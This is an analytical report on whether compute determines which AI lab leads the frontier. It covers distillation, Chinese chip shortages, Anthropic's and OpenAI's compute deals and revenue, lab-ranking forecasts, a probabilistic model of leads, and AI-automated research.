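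Copying has limits, though. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. American labs also learn from their competitors. They read Chinese papers, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after o1 was announced.

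Epoch AI concludes from this that copying doesn't help poorer labs much more than richer ones. That probably understates the poorer labs' advantage, because a lab half a year behind can copy many proven ideas, while the leader can copy only the few that its followers discovered first. scaling01 similarly argues that the frontier gives followers a general direction for improvement. But copying can only bring a lab closer to the leader, not put it ahead.

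### Distillation

Poorer labs can also learn from the leaders' models through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's developer has already paid to develop the abilities those answers reflect.

DeepSeek showed how well one model can learn from another's outputs by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples (roughly 4 billion tokens) from R1. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

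| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much distillation helps depends heavily on the subject. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA, which requires more knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH. The MATH results alone would suggest that distillation can erase a tenfold compute disadvantage.

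Evidence from broader sets of tests points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. OpenAI distils its small models from its large ones, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini scored four points lower on the ECI. Epoch AI infers from such cases that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold across a wide range of abilities. The evidence is patchy, because the savings were in training text for Olmo 3 and in parameters for GPT-5 mini, and neither translates directly into savings in compute.

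Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and alleges that MiniMax alone had over 10 million exchanges with the model. At about 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used in its Qwen experiment. Yet MiniMax's best model was about a year behind the trend in June 2026, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only five months behind in July. Access to a strong model for distillation therefore doesn't determine how close a lab gets to the frontier.

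Distilled models often do worse on tasks outside the tests their makers had in mind, and smaller ones lose more of the teacher model's ability. Reasoning well in many settings also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires many chips.

Of the three routes, distillation most clearly favours the poorer lab, because only a lab that is behind has a stronger model to learn from. But it depends on the leaders not blocking it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its flagship model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation. The claim comes from one anonymous source.

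### Can the three routes close a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI thinks labs with far less compute probably cannot close the gap completely. It guesses that distillation shrinks the gap several-fold, but that developing new algorithms and copying other labs help both sides too evenly to close the rest. It calls its evidence limited and does not rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning could let a lab with less compute catch up.

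Moonshot's Kimi K3, released three months after that assessment, broadly fits it. With equally good methods and a tenth of the leader's compute, Moonshot should have been about eight points behind the record. It was five points behind, which is consistent with getting about twice as much out of each unit of compute as the leader did.

But nobody outside Moonshot knows whether it really had only a tenth of the leaders' compute. The tenfold figure comes from the accounts of two smaller labs. Alibaba owns a cloud business, and Moonshot rents chips abroad, so both may have had considerably more compute and be less efficient than they look. Epoch AI's comparison of training runs has a similar weakness, since the largest runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch suspects that Doubao Pro, a large Chinese model from ByteDance, was inefficient for its size, as Grok 3 and Grok 4 were.

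scaling01 argues that the ECI makes Chinese models look closer than they are. The index ignores how many tokens a model needs to reach an answer, and Chinese models tend to need more. American labs also spend longer on safety tests, which may delay their releases by a month, and they were probably holding back stronger models in July. On this view, the apparent catch-up would vanish once those models came out.

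Events since then support the last point. Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 in November was about 17 points above Kimi K3's September score, a gap equal to more than a year of progress. However, the scores come from different versions of the index, and the comparison is unfair to the Chinese labs because it leaves out their autumn models, including GLM-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

### What Chinese developers say about their compute

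Chinese developers have been open about their lack of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the American ban on exports of advanced chips and had never been money. In 2026, Z.ai's Tang Jie said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

The shortage also affects users. On 15 November 2026, DeepSeek told some of them that they could no longer resume long conversations after a week of inactivity, because it had too little computing capacity. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) adds that users reported daily quotas and a cap of about 40,000 Chinese characters on each prompt. These limits don't show how much compute DeepSeek keeps for research, because a company can run short of capacity for customers while using most of its compute for R&D, as Anthropic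 did in 2026.

Four days later, a US rule took effect that requires a licence before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more. They may have had reasons to exaggerate, since Moonshot would benefit from a softer rule. One of them also expected the new limits to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

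## Does compute bring the lead, or does the lead bring compute?

More compute helps a lab take the lead, and a successful lab can get more compute, but the second effect was easier to see in 2026. Anthropic's revenue jumped before its compute spending did, and its model took first place on the ECI before most of the new chips could have contributed. So even if compute and capability match closely at a single date, we can't conclude from this that compute caused the lead.

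### How a better model turns into chips

Even if extra compute did nothing for model quality, labs' rankings by compute and by model quality could match after a year or two, because the lab with the best model would attract the most customers and investors and could rent the most chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more compute, and compute produces better AI. Compute brings the lead only in the last step.

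Anthropic's accounts show the earlier steps unusually clearly. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI) and had reached $47 billion by May (Fortune, 2026). The quarterly figures below come from Anthropic's filings, as reported by Rijo, Forlini and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

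| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Growth on the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | $3.3 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | about 67% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | 77% |

Anthropic's revenue grew about twice as fast as its compute spending in the second quarter, and compute spending grew faster in the third, as you would expect if Anthropic were using sales to pay for chips. But the spending figures overstate how many chips it added in the third quarter, because $5 billion of the total went on expensive short-term compute.

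According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending has also grown faster than OpenAI's over a longer period, at about fourfold a year compared with threefold. Anthropic ranked third in compute at the end of 2025 and first in capability by June 2026, so its faster growth was bringing its compute rank closer to its capability rank.

A lab can win the revenue that buys compute without having the highest general score, because customers pay for particular kinds of work. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough to sell widely around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. That model set off the jump in revenue, but it ranked behind the best models from OpenAI and Google on the ECI.

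### Investors, lenders and suppliers

Investors can pay for chips long before customers do. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, although its revenue was running at $13 billion a year that August. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

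Some of Anthropic's expansion began before its revenue jumped. It announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that nearly $50 billion of debt supports the plan and that lenders committed much of it in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply.

Those lenders were also relying on Anthropic's suppliers. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPUs, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips and profits from each sale, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest block of guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which also ranks later for repayment, pays 8.5%. Google made a similar promise for the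 data centres. A lab's compute can therefore depend on its suppliers' credit and on what lenders expect the lab to earn, as well as on how good its models already are.

Suppliers also invest in the labs. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in a deal for up to 2 gigawatts of its chips, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. In April 2026, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

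Between October 2025 and early September 2026, Anthropic signed agreements for at least 14.8 gigawatts of computing capacity, about ten times what it had at the end of 2025. Amazon and Google account for 11 of those gigawatts. The count comes from The Information and is detailed in 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. The deals could cost $517 billion over roughly a decade, whereas in December 2025 Anthropic had told investors it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company scrambling to meet unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork.

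### A rival's data centre changes hands

In May 2026, Anthropic began using chips that xAI had bought to train its own models. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which had over 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. That equaled about a quarter of the compute Anthropic had been using in December.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's entire cloud bill for 2025. The deal included some capacity at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

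The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX described the deal to its investors as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". Colossus 1 was worth more to Anthropic, which had more customers than it could serve, than to SpaceX, which had spare chips. Such deals bring companies' ranking by compute closer to their ranking by commercial success, even if the chips don't improve the buyer's next model.

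Anthropic wanted these chips mainly to serve its customers. It doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and ended peak-hour restrictions for some subscribers on the day it announced the deal (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). The rental may have freed other chips for research, but it came too late to explain why Claude Fable 5, released in June, was so strong.

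### OpenAI's case for buying early

OpenAI made the opposite argument to its investors in April 2026, in a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI had already identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity and planned to have 30 by 2030. OpenAI expected Anthropic to remain well behind and described its position as "materially ahead and widening".

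OpenAI reasoned that compute had begun to limit products. A lab without enough chips has to restrict its customers or charge them more, while a lab that bought early can serve hundreds of millions of people and give developers generous usage limits. Amodei had accused some unnamed competitors of spending recklessly. Kim concluded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been right to buy early and that Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand.

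The table compares the memo's forecasts for Anthropic with the path Parekh described in October. The figures are gigawatts at the end of each year.

| Year | Anthropic, according to OpenAI's memo | Anthropic, according to Parekh | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 3–4 | 5 | 5–6 (outside forecasts) |
| 2027 | 7–8 | 9.5 | "low double-digit" (its own forecast) |

If "low double-digit" means 12 gigawatts, the example Epoch AI uses, OpenAI would have about 1.6 times Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2027 under the memo's forecast. On Parekh's path, it would have about 1.3 times as much, close to the ratio at the end of 2025. Both ratios compare plans, since most of this capacity does not exist yet. But OpenAI's lead was clearly less secure than it told investors, because Anthropic could respond by signing its own contracts.

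The memo was right about the shortage, since Anthropic limited usage in the spring and paid high prices for short-term compute. Anthropic's revenue still overtook OpenAI's, and by the end of July it was reportedly $65 billion annualised, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI. The true gap is smaller, as You and Bye point out, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share. Buying compute early didn't settle which lab had the best model either. Anthropic took first place two months after the memo, OpenAI regained it with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic took it back in November.

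OpenAI is still betting on compute. Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* reported an internal projection that OpenAI would spend about $235 billion on training and running its models through 2028. According to 龙's article, OpenAI expected in August 2026 to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion.

OpenAI's early purchases are also a poor test of whether compute comes before the lead. Investors funded them after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made OpenAI the leader, so its success helped pay for the compute it later said would keep it ahead.

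### What money can't buy quickly

A lab that suddenly has money must usually wait for a data centre to open, unless another company gives up chips that are already running. In August 2026, Anthropic signed a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale for about 460 megawatts in West Virginia. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* gives late 2027 as the expected opening date. Colossus 1 added more than 300 megawatts within a month because it was already running.

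Signed contracts don't guarantee delivery either. By November, Anthropic's commitments had reached $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Almost a quarter of that, about $213.8 billion, is for arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions such as financing and permits. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027. The uncertainty is therefore mostly about capacity for later years.

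The SpaceX capacity could disappear sooner. Anthropic or SpaceX can end their two agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other, so SpaceX could take the chips back if its own lab needed them. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as writing that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". After further deals, Anthropic's payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so three months would cost almost as much as all its compute did in the third quarter.

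Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that buying compute far in advance is also risky, because the bills are fixed but customers can leave at any time. Competition may also reduce what a lab earns from a good model. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan.

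There is also a limit on how long the two leading labs can grow faster than everyone else. Renting a chip already cost about 30% more in May 2026 than at the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the likeliest cause. Together they used 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's illustration starts from 20% and has their compute grow fourfold a year while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is then

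$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The lab's share of the supply doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. The five largest American labs together used about 6 million of the 16 million H100e then running. If their combined share grew at the same rate, they would need the whole supply in less than three and a half years.

After that, the labs could grow only as fast as the supply. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. With little spare supply, a lab could increase its share only by taking chips from its rivals, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. The compute ranking might then depend even more on which lab has the most money.

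### How to tell the two directions apart

The clearest evidence would come from a lab that gained or lost a lot of compute for reasons unrelated to its models. If its models then improved or declined relative to those of similar labs, compute would be the likely cause.

Anthropic's growth in 2026 doesn't meet that standard, because its success paid for the chips. Google and Meta come closer, since search and advertising pay for most of their chips, and so does SpaceXAI, which has had a wealthy owner's backing. Among these three labs, the rank correlation between compute used in December 2025 and ECI score is 0.5, both at the end of 2025 and in August 2026. For all five labs, it is higher on both dates, at 0.9 and 0.6, as one would expect if success had brought OpenAI and Anthropic some of their compute. With only three labs, though, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to reduce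 a perfect correlation to 0.5.

R1 brought DeepSeek close to the frontier, but export controls left the company little chance of buying more advanced chips. An American lab with that success could have raised money and rented a much larger fleet of chips. DeepSeek's later models fell further behind, which suggests that compute helps a lab keep a strong position. DeepSeek may also have slipped for other reasons, including its focus on cheap models.

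The American rule on overseas chips that took effect in November 2026 could provide better evidence, because it applies to Chinese companies regardless of how good their models are. Moonshot relies on chips it rents abroad, while Alibaba has its own cloud business. If compute matters, Moonshot should fall further behind the frontier than Alibaba. American labs' efforts to stop distillation could also slow both companies, so comparing the two would be more informative than measuring their combined decline.

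Researchers might learn less from a sudden loss of compute at a leading lab. If SpaceX took its chips back and Anthropic lost a third of its compute, Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a delay of only about six weeks, too little to distinguish from the ordinary effect of release dates. Repeated delays at data centres could be more useful. Researchers could compare the compute each lab ordered with what arrived on time, then check whether the labs with the longest delays released weaker models a year later. They would need delivery dates and capacity figures that most labs don't publish.

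## What can compute tell a forecaster about who will lead?

Compute figures help a forecaster predict which labs will be near the frontier, but they help only modestly in predicting which of two close rivals will be ahead. The forecasting company FutureSearch correctly picked the lab that leads in early December 2026, despite ranking that lab last of five on compute.

### FutureSearch's pick for the end of 2026

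FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, written when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were new, ranked five labs on five factors. The last column adds each lab's rank among the five on the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026.

| Lab | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | R&D automation | Average | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 3 |
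| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 or 5 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4 or 5 |

Google had the best average, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026. It gave more weight to talent and R&D automation (the use of AI to speed up a lab's own research). It also predicted that a lack of data and compute wouldn't slow Anthropic down much. It put Google and OpenAI roughly level in second place.

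The pick is right so far, since Claude Fable 5.2 is first on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index. But the median lead on the ECI has lasted only about seven weeks. If leads end at random at that rate, Fable 5.2 has about a 70% chance of still being first at the end of December. Anthropic's chance of still being first is somewhat higher, because it could replace Fable 5.2 with a better model.

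FutureSearch's compute ranking has a correlation of −0.6 or −0.7 with the late-November order, depending on whether Meta or SpaceXAI is fourth. Its talent ranking, which is the same as its ranking for R&D automation, has a correlation of 0.9 or 1. This result isn't strong evidence that talent decides the race, because FutureSearch ranked talent by judgement, and a lab with good models tends to look as if it has good researchers. The ranking of the labs' existing models did almost as well, at 0.8 or 0.9.

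FutureSearch's compute ranking did badly partly because it put xAI and Meta second and third for the computing fleets they were still building, and OpenAI and Anthropic at the bottom, noting that both used other people's compute. A ranking by the compute each company used in December 2025 does better, with a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7. Even so, a forecaster who picked the lab using the most compute would have chosen OpenAI.

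FutureSearch gives compute little weight for newer labs too. It reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, has a deal with Nvidia for at least one gigawatt of chips, with deployment planned for early 2027. That is more than half the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. FutureSearch considers the start-up's infrastructure the best of any new lab, but its median forecast for when the start-up will reach the frontier is January 2032. The lab's first model, Inkling, entered the Artificial Analysis index in thirteenth place.

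### How AI 2027 chooses a leader

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the field. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much compute such a company would have.

Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, with chip packaging and fast memory as the main limits on production. The leading company's share of that compute would grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute would grow about 3.4-fold.

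Dean assumed purely as an illustration that OpenAI would lead, so this calculation doesn't determine which company leads. Dean gave OpenAI 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, Google's frontier lab 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's lab 6%. These shares depend partly on expected commercial success. For example, Meta's share of the chips that companies own falls because Dean expected its open models to earn too little to justify building as fast as its rivals.

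Dean's forecast of total worldwide compute has held up well. Dean expected 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that vendors had sold about 20 million. Dean also expected the leading company to average 1 million H100e during 2025, and OpenAI averaged about 0.9 million if its compute grew at a steady rate.

The forecasts for individual companies were less reliable. Dean expected Google to add 2.2 million H100e in 2025, but it added about 3.6 million. xAI was forecast to add 1.3 million, but it owned only about 0.55 million in total at the end of the year. How chips are divided between companies matters more than the total for forecasting who will lead, and it is harder to predict because it depends on each company's money and plans.

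The AI 2027 scenario's forecast of chips was good, but its forecast of AI progress was less accurate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%.

### What the November 2026 update relies on

The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts predict when AI will reach certain abilities, but not which company will reach them first. The project's model uses effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, but the forecasters have to estimate how much of it each ability requires. For full automation of coding, they originally based that estimate on the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) introduced two alternatives: how much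 AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and revenue.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) relies most on a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The study took 11 weeks, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with the pace rising from about 15 points a year on an internal index to about 29. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, the update estimates that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold.

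Lifland and colleagues conclude from this and several other methods that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Only three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%.

METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the acceleration. If that is right, differences in how well labs use AI could matter as much as differences in chips. But the public report omits the evidence for METR's conclusion. 新智元 reports that under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. Because the study covers only Anthropic, it can't show whether OpenAI or Google sped up just as much.

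### The odds for two labs

A simple model shows how much a compute lead might be worth. Suppose each lab's capability depends on its compute multiplied by its efficiency, and that the two labs' efficiencies vary independently around the same average. If *s* is the standard deviation of efficiency in powers of ten, the lab with *r* times as much compute leads with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\log_{10} r}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

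Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. The √2 is there because both labs' efficiencies vary.

The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between models from the same developer gives one value for *s*, 0.63. The spread runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which are 2.56 standard deviations apart. Since 41 is 10 to the power 1.61, *s* is 1.61 divided by 2.56. The last column shows the odds if efficiency varies about half as much.

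| Compute lead | Chance of leading, *s* = 0.63 | Chance of leading, *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 58% | 66% |
| 3 times | 70% | 87% |
| 10 times | 87% | 99% |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, which gives Anthropic a 34–42% chance of having the better model. Anthropic's rise in 2026 was therefore not very surprising. For the end of 2027, OpenAI's lead in compute is forecast to be about 1.3 times by Parekh, 1.6 times in OpenAI's memo and 1.8 times by Dean. Across that range and both values of *s*, OpenAI has a 55–73% chance of having a better model than Anthropic.

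First place among five labs is harder to predict. The next table shows the results of applying the same model to Epoch AI's central estimates of compute used in December 2025. If compute made no difference, each lab would have a 20% chance of ranking first.

| Lab | Chance of first place, *s* = 0.63 | Chance of first place, *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 37% |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 31% |
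| Anthropic | 20% | 17% |
| Meta's lab | 16% | 12% |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 3% |

Even with the lower value of *s*, the lab with the most compute is more likely to lose than to win.

The true *s* for leading labs is uncertain but probably below 0.63, because the 41-fold spread covers many small models as well as flagships, and errors in the compute figures make it look wider than it is. Labs can also hold back a model that turns out badly, and they copy each other's methods, so their efficiencies don't vary independently.

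Comparisons between leading models also fit a lower value of *s*. A difference of one standard deviation between two labs is a factor of 2.7 if *s* is 0.3 and almost 8 if it is 0.63. Anthropic got roughly 1.1 to 2.4 times as much as OpenAI out of each unit of compute in mid-2026, and GPT-5 slightly beat Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute. But a new method as important as reasoning training can open larger gaps until other labs adopt it.

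Errors in the compute estimates also bring the odds closer to even. The effect is small for labs' current compute. With *s* at 0.3, allowing for Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic lowers the 66% chance by less than one percentage point. Forecasts of future compute can be much further off, as Dean's figure for xAI was. If the forecast for each lab has a standard deviation of a factor of two, a threefold lead gives a 79% chance instead of 87%.

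### How to use compute figures

A forecaster should start with the compute a lab uses, since FutureSearch's ranking shows how inaccurate a list based on the compute companies hold can be. R&D compute would be an even better starting point where separate figures for it are available.

The date of the compute figure also matters. Six to twelve months before the forecast date is a reasonable choice, because a lab needs time to install chips, train a model and test it. Dean allowed seven to eleven months for training alone in each of the large runs before 2027. Meta's lab roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, but its models didn't improve much until 2026.

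A forecaster should usually start with the current ranking and adjust it for compute. The previous year's ranking predicted the end-2025 order better than compute did, and it already reflects differences in efficiency that outsiders can't measure directly. Compute is more useful when two labs have similar capabilities but one has many more chips, or when a lab's compute has recently grown much faster than its rivals'.

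It is safer to forecast which labs will be in the leading group than which lab will be first. The three labs that used the most compute in December 2025 were also the top three on the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026. Picking three of the five labs at random would have produced the right group one time in ten. The same forecast would have failed in September, when Google had fallen behind Meta and SpaceXAI. It is therefore better to predict that a lab will reach the leading group at some point in a year than to predict that it will be there on a particular day.

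Google's results in autumn 2026 also show the risk of dismissing a lab that has a lot of compute. In August, SemiAnalysis declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). Less than three months later, Gemini 4 Carbon briefly took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Forecasts for the United States and China

Chip supply gives a clearer forecast of which country will lead than of which lab will, because the compute gap between countries is larger and each country has several labs. Suppose five American labs each have ten times as much compute as each of five Chinese labs. With *s* at 0.63, a Chinese lab has a 13% chance of beating a given American lab. But the best of the five Chinese labs has only about a 5% chance of beating the best of the five American labs, because the American labs also have five chances to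 do unusually well.

China could also become a much stronger competitor by dividing its chips differently, without increasing its share of the world's total. Dean expected China's share of the AI compute in use to stay at about 13%, but thought the share going to frontier AI would rise from 2–3% of the world total to 12% by the end of 2027. This would happen if China put 90% of its AI compute into a single national project. The project would then have 60% as much compute as OpenAI and, under the two-lab model, a 30–40% chance of being ahead.

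Dean's starting point may be too high, though. Dean credited China's four largest technology companies with 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% a year later, excluding smuggled chips. Dean also assumed that China used about half of the compute in countries outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. The American rule of November 2026 could reduce that use. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects regional shares to 2031, draws heavily on Dean's work, so it adds little independent support for these numbers.

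Some forecasts of a Chinese lead don't rely on chips. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* says a visible lead is possible because Chinese models have reached the top five on broad leaderboards. State of AI Report also counts as a success its 2025 prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard. But no Chinese model has ever ranked first on the ECI, so whether such a forecast comes true depends heavily on the leaderboard used.

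### Will AI-run research make compute count for more?

If AI systems take over most research work, skilled researchers will become less scarce, and chips for experiments may become the main limit on research. Dean expected experiments to take 35% of the leading company's compute by late 2027, up from 4% in 2024. Dean expected about 6% to go to running the AI researchers themselves, because running more of them would leave too little compute for their experiments. If all labs had equally good AI researchers, the lab with the most chips could test the most ideas.

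A lab's AI researchers could also make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. Each model had up to 40 hours on one H100. It chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code. This coding system was the same for every model. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

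Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. It has doubled with every 4.6-point gain in capability on the ECI.

These trends give a rough idea of how large a lead in AI researchers would cancel out a rival's lead in compute for experiments.

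| Rival's compute lead | ECI lead needed to match it | Equivalent head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.5 points | 1 month |
| 1.5 times | 2.7 points | 2 months |
| 3 times | 7 points | 5 months |
| 10 times | 15 points | 10 months |

OpenAI had roughly 1.25 times as much R&D compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. On these trends, Anthropic could have made up the difference with AI researchers about one month ahead of OpenAI's. A Chinese lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need to be ten months ahead of them, but most Chinese labs are at least five months behind.

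The table probably overstates what better AI researchers can do. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear scores, and when they hid the scoring method on four of them, efficiency fell by about half. None of the 540 official submissions they classified contained a truly new idea. The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating. Doubling this efficiency lets a lab get the same result in half the time on the same chips. Having twice as many chips isn't quite equivalent, because the lab can run more experiments at once but still has to wait for each round to finish before learning from it.

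Evidence from inside the labs is mixed on how much AI speeds up their work. METR's study found a large acceleration at Anthropic, whereas Google's October 2026 safety report found no significant end-to-end acceleration, though DeepMind's chief later described a larger effect. The two labs may measure progress differently. But if Anthropic did benefit more from AI than Google, that would help explain how it stayed ahead in 2026 with less compute.

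Google is already buying chips partly because it expects much greater automation. 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's strategy chief, conceded in August that today's systems are far from able to redesign themselves. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba expected AI to gain that ability in 2027 or 2028.

Compute will probably matter more if rival labs' AI researchers stay about equally good, since each lab will then have more worthwhile experiments than it can run. It could matter less while one lab is clearly ahead in automating research. For 2027, a forecaster might reasonably give more weight to a reliable three-month lead in AI-run research than to a 1.5-fold lead in chips, although outsiders know even less about that research lead than about the chips.
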